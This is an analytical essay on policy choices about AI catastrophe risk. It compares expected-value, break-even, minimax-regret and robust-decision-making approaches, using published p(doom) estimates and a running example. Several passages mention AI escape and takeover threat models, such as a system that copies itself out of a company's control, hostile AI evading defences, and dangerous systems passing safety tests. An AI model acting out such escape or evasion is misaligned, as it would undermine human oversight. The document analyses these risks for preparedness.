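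Elster also points out that a number elicited from someone need not be a sound basis for action, and the survey answers that shrank 600,000-fold when the wording changed support this. Phillips-Robins replies that the remedy for bad estimates is better ones, because policymakers have time to work systematically and allow for known biases, and the same biases affect the intuitions behind the precautionary principle. This is a fair reply, but better estimates need better evidence, and months of argument in the forecasting tournament hardly changed anyone's forecast. A stronger Bayesian defence is that a decision may not need a good estimate.

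### How much precision the decision needs

In the running example, with p as the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected values are

Proceed: 100 × (1 − p) − 1000 × p = 100 − 1100p

Staged: 70 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 70 − 120p

Halt: 0.

Proceed is better than Staged when 980p is less than 30, which means p is below about 3.1 per cent. Staged is better than Halt when 120p is less than 70, which means p is below about 58.3 per cent. Someone who is sure only that p lies between 5 and 50 per cent therefore knows enough to choose Staged.

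*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reproduces estimates of the probability of doom that the campaign group PauseAI collected from well-known figures in AI. The estimates range from less than 0.01 per cent to more than 95 per cent, but most are far from either of the two thresholds.

| Value of p | Best option | Published estimates in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.1% | Proceed | Yann LeCun, AI researcher: below 0.01%; superforecasters: 0.38% |
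| 3.1% to 58.3% | Staged | Elon Musk: 10–20%; Dario Amodei: 10–25%; Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher: 20%; Geoffrey Hinton: 50% |
| Above 58.3% | Halt | Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster: 70%; Dan Hendrycks, AI safety researcher: above 80%; Eliezer Yudkowsky: above 95% |

The list gives Hinton's estimate as 50 per cent, although he has since described 10 per cent as not unreasonable. Both figures fall in the same row. The median for the AI experts in the tournament was 3 per cent, which is almost exactly on the lower threshold, so a small change could move it to a different row.

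These published figures do not quite measure p, because they reflect the precautions people may take and usually also the chance that nobody builds very powerful AI. Growiec and Prettner show how much this can matter by splitting the risk into steps. Let p₁ be the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, p₃ the chance that its aims conflict with human welfare from the start, and p₄ the chance that aims which were good at first go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Then

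p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If p₁ is 20 per cent and the others are 10 per cent each, the total is 0.38 per cent, the same as the superforecasters' median. (These four values are illustrative and did not come from the superforecasters.) For a decision about what to do once such AI is certain to arrive, p₁ drops out and the figure rises to 1.9 per cent. If the AI is also certain to take over, the figure is 19 per cent. The tournament's follow-up question, which was conditional on AI having transformed the world by 2070, gives a probability closer to the kind used in the table. The superforecasters' answer was 1 per cent, which is below the lower threshold, and the experts' was 6 per cent, which is above it.

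The thresholds also depend on the values in the table. If the catastrophe counted as −10,000 instead of −1000, Proceed would be best only below about 0.3 per cent, and Staged would be the better choice even at the probability superforecasters gave in the follow-up question. If the tests missed one dangerous system in ten, and each miss led to the full loss of 1000, Staged would be worth −145 in the dangerous state and Halt would become best above about 33 per cent. A rough probability is therefore enough only with a reasonable idea of how bad the outcomes are and how well the safeguards work.

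### Break-even analysis

Regulators call this break-even analysis. They ask how large an unknown quantity would have to be for a policy's benefits to equal its costs, and then whether the true figure is likely to be above or below that. Sunstein recommends the method for bounded uncertainty, where even a wide range may be enough to decide, as it was for the $10 million safeguard with benefits of at least $20 million.

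Sunstein thinks the method fails when the range has no useful limits. In his example, a technology brings benefits of $900 million and might cause a wide spectrum of exceptionally serious harms, to which nobody can attach probabilities. If the harm were a loss of $900 billion, a regulator could calculate a break-even probability of one in a thousand. But she would then have to judge whether the real probability was higher or lower, and Sunstein has assumed that she can't. He also imagines a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anywhere from nothing to $900 billion or far more. In that case she could not even calculate the break-even probability.

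Sunstein puts AI among the hard cases. He asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10 per cent, 20, 40 or 60, and sees no basis on which anyone could answer. But in the running example, 10, 20 and 40 per cent all lead to Staged and only 60 leads to Halt, so someone could be unable to choose among the first three and still know what to do. Sunstein's doubt prevents a decision only if it extends to whether p is above 3 per cent or below 58.

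### What economists get from a rough number

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, this would justify spending around 5 per cent of GDP a year, if the spending worked. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

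Jones's model then allows for spending that only partly works. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent over a decade, at most half of it can be removed, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year. If the risk is 0.5 per cent, that falls to 8.3 per cent, and on the same assumptions some spending is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds about 0.24 per cent. When Jones drew the risk at random from between 0 and 2 per cent and varied the other assumptions too, the best policy in most cases was to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP. The exceptions were mostly cases where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. These results don't count future generations. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was, only that it was far above current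 spending.

The conclusion holds even if the probability estimate is far off, but it also depends on how much spending reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that either. The argument supports paying for protection, so someone who wants AI development to continue could accept it.

Growiec and Prettner ask a question closer to the choice between Proceed and Halt: how much risk of extinction should people accept in return for much faster growth? They compare total welfare without the new AI, W₀, with welfare if it arrives and all goes well, W₁. If extinction has zero value and would happen immediately, the gamble breaks even when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

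p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

They assume that AI would raise annual growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent, and they discount the future at 3 per cent a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the acceptable risk is about 45 per cent. If each doubling adds less than the one before, so that welfare approaches a ceiling, the acceptable risk falls to 0.28 per cent in their baseline case, and to about 0.001 per cent if people are more averse to risk. It falls because people near the ceiling would gain little from further growth compared with what they would lose in a catastrophe.

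One assumption about the value of wealth changes the answer 160-fold or more, which is comparable to the gap between the sceptical and concerned groups of forecasters. Two people who agreed on p could therefore still disagree about whether to build the technology. Growiec and Prettner prefer to assume a ceiling because it fits most estimates of how averse individuals are to risk. But they warn that how people spread their spending over a lifetime may be a poor guide to how much risk humanity should take with its survival.

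### Keeping more than one probability

Someone who finds a single figure dishonest, but does not want to throw the evidence away, can use a set of probabilities containing every value of p that she considers defensible. She calculates each option's expected value for every p in the set, and if one option is always best, she chooses it. With a set from 5 to 50 per cent, she would choose Staged. The result is less clear with a set from the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent to the concerned group's 20 per cent.

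| Option | Expected value if p is 0.12% | Expected value if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 98.7 | −120 |
| Staged | 69.9 | 46 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

Staged beats Halt at every probability in the range, so both groups can agree to reject Halt. They disagree about Proceed, and theorists have proposed several rules for such cases.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized a rule in 1989 under which the chooser picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values here are −120, 46 and 0, so she picks Staged. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed any option that is best for at least one probability in the set. That permits both Proceed and Staged, and she must choose between them on other grounds. The economist Truman Bewley suggested staying with the status quo unless an alternative is better for every probability in the set. A country that already leaves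 AI unrestricted would then continue to do so, a country that already tests would keep testing, and a country that had halted development would move to Staged.

She could also average the probabilities, weighting each by how much she trusts its source. If she gives the concerned group's figure more than about 15 per cent of the weight and the sceptical group's figure the rest, the average exceeds the 3.1 per cent threshold. So even someone who trusts the sceptical group five times as much as the concerned group should prefer Staged.

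The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out in 2010 that using a set of probabilities rather than a single one can lead people to refuse free money. Suppose one bet pays $15 if an event happens and costs $10 if it does not, while another pays $15 if the event does not happen and costs $10 if it does. Together they yield $5 whatever happens, but someone whose probabilities run from 10 to 80 per cent might reject each bet because she would expect to lose money on it at one end of the range. She can avoid this by considering the bets together, though a government whose departments decide separately may find that difficult.

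Choosing which estimates to include in the set causes more trouble for AI. If she counts Kokotajlo's 70 per cent as defensible, the lowest expected values become −670 for Proceed, −14 for Staged and 0 for Halt, and the cautious rule switches to Halt. If she includes every value from 0 to 100 per cent, the rule becomes plain maximin. Anyone who uses a set still has to judge which estimates are reasonable enough to include, but that is easier than judging which one is right.

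### Pascal's wager

Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting these probabilities into any expected-value calculation. Some people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent all the lives that might otherwise follow. Preventing extinction then becomes everyone's top priority, however improbable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor liken this to Pascal's wager, in which even a minute chance that God exists makes belief rational, because the reward and the punishment are infinite. They add that the calculation is dangerous even when the values are finite. With billions of lives at stake, an estimated risk of 1 per cent could justify stopping AI development, even if the estimate had no method behind it.

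A natural reply is to limit how bad extinction is assumed to be. The American judge Richard Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion, and considered the fear that particle accelerators might create an exotic form of matter that would destroy the Earth. At $600 trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected cost of $600,000, which is too little to justify cancelling a major experiment. If extinction were a million times worse, the same chance would have an expected cost of $600 billion. Phillips-Robins thinks an infinite value is implausible, since people accept some risk of death for other things, but concedes that any limit is arbitrary and that the result depends heavily on which limit one chooses.

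Limits on value also constrain arguments for building AI. In one of Growiec and Prettner's cases, people value extra wealth so highly that the welfare from AI-driven growth is infinite, so the best policy is to build the AI unless extinction is certain. Anyone who rejects Pascal's reasoning about doom should also reject it about abundance.

Another reply is to distrust claims more the larger they are. Suppose a reasonable person gives one chance in ten to a claim that a programme will save ten lives, and one in 10,000 to a claim that it will save a thousand. The expected number of lives saved is 1 for the first claim and 0.1 for the second. Phillips-Robins notes that some plausible models of how people should learn from uncertain estimates give this kind of result.

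Ignoring probabilities below some cut-off works less well. Phillips-Robins compares saving one life for certain with a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million, which is plainly better. If the probability falls by the same small proportion again and the number of lives saved rises enormously, the new option seems better still. After about 460,000 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is down to 1 per cent, and it keeps falling with each further step. Anyone who wants to stop before the chance becomes negligible has to identify the step at which a slightly smaller chance of a vastly greater good became the worse option. A cut-off's effect also depends on how the danger is divided up. A regulator who ignored any risk below one in 10,000 would approve 1,000 AI systems that each had a one-in-20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and so accept a total risk of almost 5 per cent.

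A simpler answer for AI is that the disputed estimates are not tiny. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about one in 260, and the experts' 3 per cent is about one in 33. People insure their houses against less likely losses. Jones's calculation also doesn't depend on astronomical stakes, because it uses the ordinary value of a life and doesn't count people not yet born.

This answers the comparison with Pascal but not the complaint that the numbers are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of an alien landing. Without evidence, nobody would believe a forecast of one, even if it gave an 80 per cent chance. The AI estimates have at least some reasons behind them, such as the RAND team's findings. Those reasons are too weak to fix p at 3 rather than 1 per cent, but they make one in a million hard to defend. A government that acted as if p were that low would owe its citizens an explanation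 too.

### What regulators do with catastrophes they cannot quantify

American agencies already have to compare the costs and benefits of their major rules, following Office of Management and Budget guidance called Circular A-4. The 2003 edition allows for effects that nobody can quantify. An agency can use break-even analysis or consider postponing a rule while it collects data, though Circular A-4 notes that delay has costs too.

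Agencies have tended to leave catastrophes out of their analyses. Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory assessment that tried to calculate the value of preventing a pandemic, a bioterrorist attack or harm from hostile AI. Some of the climate models the government used to estimate the damage from carbon dioxide omitted extreme warming. The Supreme Court has also let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances.

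Including the extremes is difficult because the result can depend almost entirely on them. Climate scientists have estimated a 90 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause two to five degrees of warming, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance of more than five. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, warming above six degrees is very unlikely. If they have a "fat tail", in which extreme events are much more likely, the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1 per cent. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that with a fat enough tail and standard assumptions about welfare, the expected loss becomes infinite, and society should spend nearly all its income on prevention. Growiec and Prettner similarly find for AI that, even if welfare has no ceiling, people should give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per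 cent chance of immediate extinction.

Phillips-Robins takes such results as a reason to start with the numbers but not to rely on them alone. A proposed amendment to Circular A-4 would have agencies quantify catastrophic risks as far as they can and also explain in words why the policy makes sense, especially when the calculations depend on a very small chance of a very large loss. The amendment is meant to stop agencies from overlooking a catastrophe without demanding impossible precision from those that want to prevent one. An accompanying executive order would require each relevant agency to report every year on the catastrophic risks in its field, including experts' estimates, their uncertainty and proposals for action. Non-binding principles would discourage agencies from dismissing a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.

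The office revised the circular in 2023. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the new edition applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until February 2025, when the office rescinded it and restored the 2003 text. Under the 2003 text, an agency that wanted to justify a rule against AI catastrophe could still calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the rule's benefits to cover its costs. It would then have to persuade its reviewers, and perhaps a court, that the true probability was at least that high.

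## The case for policies that do well across many futures

An agency that cannot show a court how likely AI catastrophe is might still be able to show that its policy would not be a terrible mistake, whatever happened. Savage, whose theorem supports the use of exact probabilities, also proposed a rule that doesn't use them. The rule, minimax regret, captures this idea by choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

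In the running example, regret means falling short of Proceed if AI is benign, and of Halt if it is dangerous.

| Option | Regret if AI is benign | Regret if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Staged | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Halt | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret therefore picks Staged, where maximin picked Halt. Maximin ignores missed gains, such as a cure that nobody discovers, while minimax regret counts them like any other loss. As a result, minimax regret sometimes favors a riskier policy. If benign AI were worth 10,000 under Proceed and 7,000 under Staged, the largest regrets would be 1,000 for Proceed, 3,000 for Staged and 10,000 for Halt, and the rule would pick Proceed.

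Someone who distrusts the safety tests will get a different answer. If a dangerous system could pass them all and then do its full damage, Staged's largest regret would be 1000, and the rule would favor Halt, whose largest regret is 100. The rule also leads to the same choice whether someone thinks the danger is remote or likely, because it uses no probabilities. Someone who can put the probability within a range needs a version of the rule that uses that range.

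### From a range to a decision

The economist Charles Manski worked out such a version for medicine. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes a doctor who must either watch a patient or aggressively treat a disease the patient may not have. On the paper's scale, a patient who is only watched has a welfare of 1 if healthy and 0 if sick. Aggressive treatment neutralises the disease but has side effects, so welfare is some value U between 0 and 1 whether or not the patient was ill.

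If p is the probability of illness, watching has an expected welfare of 1 − p. Treatment is better when U is greater than that, which means when p is above 1 − U. Now suppose the doctor knows only that p lies between a low value L and a high value H, with 1 − U somewhere in between. Watching is most regrettable if p turns out to be H, and treating is most regrettable if p turns out to be L:

largest regret from watching = H − (1 − U)

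largest regret from treating = (1 − U) − L

Treating has the smaller of the two when

(L + H)/2 > 1 − U,

so the doctor should treat if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold.

The same arithmetic works for AI if 1 stands for a future without a catastrophe, 0 for a catastrophe, and U for a future with safeguards that remove the danger. Suppose the safeguards use up 5 per cent of everything people would otherwise have, so that U is 0.95 and the threshold is 5 per cent. The middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The midpoint of that range, about 6.1 per cent, is above the threshold, which favours the safeguards. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. Every probability from 0 to 1 per cent is below the threshold, so the safeguards would not be worthwhile anywhere in that range.

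If someone cannot narrow the range at all, it runs from 0 to 100 per cent, with a midpoint of 50. That person should accept the safeguards unless they cost more than half of everything. Complete ignorance would therefore justify paying about eight times as much for protection as the experts' range does.

Of the experts' estimates, only the lowest and highest affect the result. If the highest were 9 per cent instead of 12, the midpoint would be 4.6 per cent and the rule would no longer favour the safeguards, even if every other estimate stayed the same. The result also assumes that the safeguards always work. If they removed only half the danger, the threshold would rise to about 9.5 per cent, and the experts' original range would no longer justify them.

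A range makes less difference in the running example. If p can be anywhere between the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's 20 per cent, the largest shortfall in expected value is 166 for Proceed, 29 for Staged and 99 for Halt, so Staged is still the choice under the rule by a wide margin.

### An option nobody would choose

Adding an option can change which of the existing options minimax regret recommends, even if it doesn't recommend the new one. This odd result can't occur with expected value or maximin. Suppose someone proposes Fortify, which would stop AI development and rebuild the world's hospitals, power grids and computer networks to withstand attack. If AI is dangerous, the new defences would protect against attacks by systems already in use, and the outcome would be worth 60, which is better than under Halt. If AI is benign, most of the money would be wasted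 and the outcome would be worth −200.

| Option | Regret if AI is benign | Regret if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1060 | 1060 |
| Staged | 30 | 110 | 110 |
| Halt | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Fortify | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Adding Fortify changes the rule's choice from Staged to Halt, even though Fortify itself is far from being chosen and the values of the other three options are the same as before.

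One can defend the regret rule's dependence on which options are listed. Regret measures a missed opportunity, and people can miss only the opportunities they had, so a longer list may give them more to regret. That is a reasonable attitude for a person looking back on a decision, but it is less attractive as a procedure for governments, because a lobbyist could change the decision by proposing a policy that nobody intended to adopt. A government that uses the rule should at least settle the list of options before anyone calculates the regrets.

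### Running the analysis backwards

Minimax regret requires a complete table of options, possible futures and the outcome of each option in each future. Robust decision making (RDM) is for people who don't yet agree on what the table should contain, and it lets them invent better options during the analysis.

Robust decision making (RDM) grew out of arguments at RAND about what computer models are good for. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged supporters of RAND's combat simulations to predict how the war would go. The supporters declined, saying that the simulations provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth if it came from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. One answer, which underlies RDM, is that such a model can still help people find the assumptions under which a plan would fail.

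*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts RDM with "predict-then-act", in which people settle on a forecast and then choose the best plan for it. If they can't agree on the forecast, they argue about that instead of the plan, and if they agree on a wrong one, the plan may fail. RDM starts with a plan and works backwards to the futures in which it would fail. The running example can illustrate its four steps on a small scale.

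The people involved first frame the decision by listing their aims, options and uncertainties, and saying what would count as failure. In the example, a plan fails if its regret is more than 75. Three things are uncertain: whether AI is dangerous, what share of dangerous systems the tests would miss (0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent), and how much Staged would lose through delay if AI is benign (30, 60 or 90). Each missed system does the full damage of 1000.

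Analysts then run every plan through many combinations of assumptions. This example has only 30 combinations, but a real study has hundreds or thousands and needs a computer model to work out the results. Next, analysts search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes, which one can do by eye in this example.

| Plan | Conditions under which it fails | Failures in 30 futures |
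|---|---|---|
| Proceed | AI is dangerous | 15 |
| Halt | AI is benign | 15 |
| Staged | AI is dangerous and tests miss 5% or more, or AI is benign and delay costs 90 | 11 |

Finally, the participants compare the trade-offs between the plans, and repeat the process if they think they can improve one. In the table, the Staged plan copes with dangerous AI as long as the tests are good, so a first improvement would be to add a way to check the tests.

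An adaptive plan provides for this by combining actions to take now, signposts to monitor, and further actions prepared in case a signpost passes some threshold. AI companies' commitments to add safeguards when a system reaches a certain test result have the same form. In the example, auditors could regularly slip systems they know to be dangerous into the tests. If the tests missed more than 2 per cent of them, the government would pause development until the tests were repaired. Suppose the pause costs another 10 and the repaired tests miss nothing. Staged would then fail in only 5 of the 30 futures, all with benign AI and very slow testing.

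The prepared response needs as much thought as the signpost. If the government permanently stopped development after any bad audit, it would also do so in futures where AI was benign, and the plan would fail in 9 cases instead of 5. Both figures hold only if the audit comes before a dangerous system slips through.

### A water plan and an insurance law

Planners outside AI have used this method. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of southern California, drew up a 25-year plan to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. RAND later helped the agency test the plan in 200 cases that combined different assumptions about the climate, how well the agency carried out the plan, and social and economic conditions. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including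 the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the best estimate. According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan failed in nearly 120 cases.

The plan's costs were high when three of the six uncertain factors combined: a fall of at least 10 per cent in rain and snow, a drop of at least 3 per cent in the amount that seeped into the region's aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan would do reasonably well.

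RAND then tested an adaptive version with the same early actions. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply and demand, and act if the gap had grown too large. This reduced failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also invested early in recycling and in storing surplus water for dry years, which reduced failures to 25. Adding every improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures but been the hardest to carry out. The plan won support even from customers who doubted that the climate was changing.

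Most of the improvement therefore came from checking and correcting the plan, without a better weather forecast. But this approach suits water shortages because they usually develop over years, the agency can measure them, and it can still build a recycling plant after it sees a shortage coming. An adaptive plan for AI would do as well only if people had comparable warning and enough time to use it.

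RDM can also expose an assumption that has decided an argument without anyone defending it. When Congress debated renewing the federal guarantee for terrorism insurance in 2007, one issue was whether it would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 factors. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that uninsured owners would get nothing, and had concluded that the guarantee would be costly. Almost any other assumption about compensation reversed that result, and Congress renewed the guarantee.

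Arguments about AI contain similar assumptions. Cowen's case for going ahead depends partly on what China would do if America slowed down, and the case for a treaty depends on whether governments would comply with it. A study like the one on insurance would vary these assumptions to find which ones change the choice of policy. Politicians could then focus their debate on those.

### How far anyone has done this for AI

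No published study appears to have applied the full method to AI catastrophe. Lempert (2025) makes a general case for it in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*. He argues that prediction-based methods can undermine trust when experts and decision makers are both sure to be surprised, and he prefers to use several models and look for robust solutions. RAND's 2025 study of extinction resembles RDM's search for failures, but it examined routes to extinction rather than competing policies.

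Sarma and colleagues come closer to a strategy, although they reason about the options rather than simulate them. They want governments to treat forecasts of powerful AI as military planners treat a crisis over Taiwan. The planners prepare for it because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, without waiting to agree on its probability. Some investments would be useful whether such AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, or through methods quite unlike today's. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination.

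Other policies depend on timing, and different ones should respond to different evidence. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, because a system that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it. Help for displaced workers can wait for observed effects on jobs, provided governments have already built the programmes to deliver it.

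Sarma and colleagues also suggest signposts that should prompt governments to reconsider plans that assume slow progress, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against making the response automatic. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and many other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them led to dramatic changes in policy. People disagree about what a milestone means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could have foreseen.

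The advice is realistic, but the water plan worked partly because the agency knew in advance how large a gap would call for action. Officials who promise only to reconsider have no such threshold, and may spend the available time arguing about whether the signpost was important. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that some heads of leading AI companies expect general AI within one to four years, which would be too soon for many of the recommended preparations to be ready.

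AI companies' safety policies already set thresholds for action, but Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they concentrate on prevention and include little about what several organisations should do together if prevention fails. One neglected case is a system that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and contradictions before a crisis, and a company that failed to carry out its plan might forfeit a bond.

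There are also proposals to simulate tens of thousands of possible futures for organisations working on AI policy. An organisation could use such a simulation to find out which events would disrupt its plans, such as a blockade of Taiwan that cut off the supply of advanced chips.

### A first attempt at a model

The nearest thing to an RDM study of AI is a pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. It uses human ratings where a full study would use a simulation. The team considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each kind, they collected scenarios that differed on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm. The questions allow eight combinations of answers, and when several scenarios fitted the same combination,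 the team chose the most severe.

They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as containing the deployment of an AI system, and rated 13 of them against the scenarios. For each pairing, a rater judged whether the capability applied, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scored how effective it would be and how much harm it might do to others.

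The ratings can be used to compare decision rules. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects. Another counts only capabilities that nothing else can replace, and a third covers only the seven scenarios that could end in an existential catastrophe. Most rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If that result held up, governments could start on those two before agreeing on how cautious to be.

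The results were very different under one rule, which counted only capabilities that would stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 per cent of the scenarios, while containing deployment qualified in 32 per cent, the highest figure. In these ratings, coordination helps a little in almost every scenario but rarely stops the crisis. The team also found that some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had prepared only 11 would still fail.

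Mengesha and colleagues stress that these figures are only illustrations. They assigned the ratings themselves, and no capability got more than two ratings. But the difference between helping often and helping decisively also matters for the policies that people most often recommend as robust.

### Englander's question

Among policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe resilience as the most neglected part of a broad portfolio of defences that also includes alignment, and they want to make it central. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. There they compared AI to electricity and the internet,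 and rejected treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. If people keep control of AI, society has to cope mainly with accidents and misuse.

Englander, the reader who had questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about restrictions, also asked whether policies shouldn't have to be helpful on balance when the risk is high, and not only when it is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's test is biased against protective measures because it depends only on how a policy performs if AI is benign, when protection isn't needed. A protective measure can pass only if its other benefits make up for its drawbacks. By the same standard, a shipowner would never carry a lifeboat, which is dead weight on every voyage that doesn't need it. In the running example, Staged fails the test because it is worth 30 less than Proceed if AI is benign.

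A robust policy has to do tolerably well whether or not AI proves catastrophically dangerous, so considering only the dangerous case would be as mistaken as ignoring it. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone could defend almost any amount of spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Badly designed rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, or prevent people from using AI for defence. Nobody can count the inventions that such rules discourage, so it is easy to give those losses too little weight.

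| Policy | If the danger is negligible | If the danger is high |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Limits ordinary accidents, epidemics and cyberattacks | Blocks some routes to catastrophe, but may not stop an AI that looks for others |
| Incident reporting | Helps companies correct common faults | Helps if small failures come first and somebody acts on them |
| Evaluation | Shows buyers and regulators what a system can do | Helps if the tests detect the danger and somebody has the power to stop the system |
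| Safety research | Makes AI products more reliable | Could remove the cause of the danger, if it succeeds in time |

All four policies do some good in the middle column, which is why people who disagree about the danger can support them. In the last column, each policy except resilience has a condition attached, and resilience has a caveat.

The most detailed recent argument for resilience, Jackson's (2026) RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, has the same gap. Jackson expects accidents to become normal in a world full of AI. He imagines four futures, in which the costs of AI range from much smaller than the benefits to much larger, and argues that resilience would be valuable in all of them. Suppose that AI brings a country benefits of 100 a year and costs of 95, for a gain of 5. A rival that gets the same AI five years later, but with costs 5 per cent lower, would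 gain 9.75 a year and overtake the leader in total gains a little over ten years after the leader began. If the leader's costs were 105, it would lose 5 a year while the rival would still gain 0.25.

This is a good reason for countries to invest in resilience even if they care only about competition. But even Jackson's worst future, an "AI firestorm" of frequent and destructive incidents, stops short of human extinction, which is the case that worries Englander. A society can recover only if people survive, so Jackson's four futures cannot show how much resilience would help in that case.

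Some forms of resilience could help before the damage became total. Better-protected power grids and laboratories would make it harder for an AI to gain the control over physical systems that the RAND team thought it would need, and early detection of new diseases would give communities more time to isolate themselves. But unlike an accident, a capable AI with hostile aims could look for a way round these defences. The defences would also do little against a peaceful but permanent loss of control.

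Suppose, in the running example, that resilience lowers the payoff by 2 if AI is benign and halves the damage if it is dangerous. Proceed with resilience then gives 98 if AI is benign and −500 if it is dangerous. Its expected value would be higher than that of Staged up to a probability of danger of about 5.9 per cent, instead of 3.1 per cent without resilience. But its largest regret would be 500, ten times that of Staged. To match Staged on that measure, resilience would have to prevent 95 per cent of the damage.

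Adding the same measures to Staged gives 68 if AI is benign and −25 if it is dangerous. The largest regret falls from 50 to 32, the lowest of any option in the example. On these numbers, resilience is worth adding to restrictions but is a poor replacement for them. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the numbers because they think restrictions make the danger worse. Their case would then depend on that claim, not on resilience doing well across many futures.

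Incident reporting, evaluation and safety research produce knowledge, which helps only if someone has the authority and the will to act on it. A government could adopt all three, satisfying both people who worry about AI catastrophe and people who don't, and still have no power to stop a company from releasing a system that had failed every test.

### Choosing the futures

Critics can reply that analysts using RDM still have to argue about probabilities, which the method is supposed to avoid, when they decide which futures to include. In the small study above, Staged failed in 11 futures out of 30, against 15 each for Proceed and Halt. The tests in those futures missed between 0 and 10 per cent of dangerous systems. If the analyst had chosen miss rates of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent instead, Staged would have failed in 20 of the 30 and come last. Anyone who defends the original choice has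 to say that bad tests are less likely, or at least less plausible, than good ones, and either claim is a judgement of probability.

The definition of failure matters just as much. If failure meant regret above 100, Halt would never fail and would beat Staged even with the original set of futures.

Planners have made such choices badly. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios the American government used to plan for national emergencies involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards those needed for attacks. Britain's register of national risks put pandemic influenza at the top from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues propose announcing the dimensions along which scenarios will differ and then covering every combination,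 which at least lets outsiders see which choices the planners made. But counting every combination equally is also a choice, and a critic could say that it treats a far-fetched scenario as seriously as a likely one.

Manski's own work has had this problem. He and his colleagues once applied minimax regret to climate policy by assuming that one of six prominent climate models was correct. Dominitz and Manski now say that nothing justifies that assumption. They propose giving each possible state of the world a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, for how far it belongs on the list, and multiplying the regrets in that state by this number. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1.

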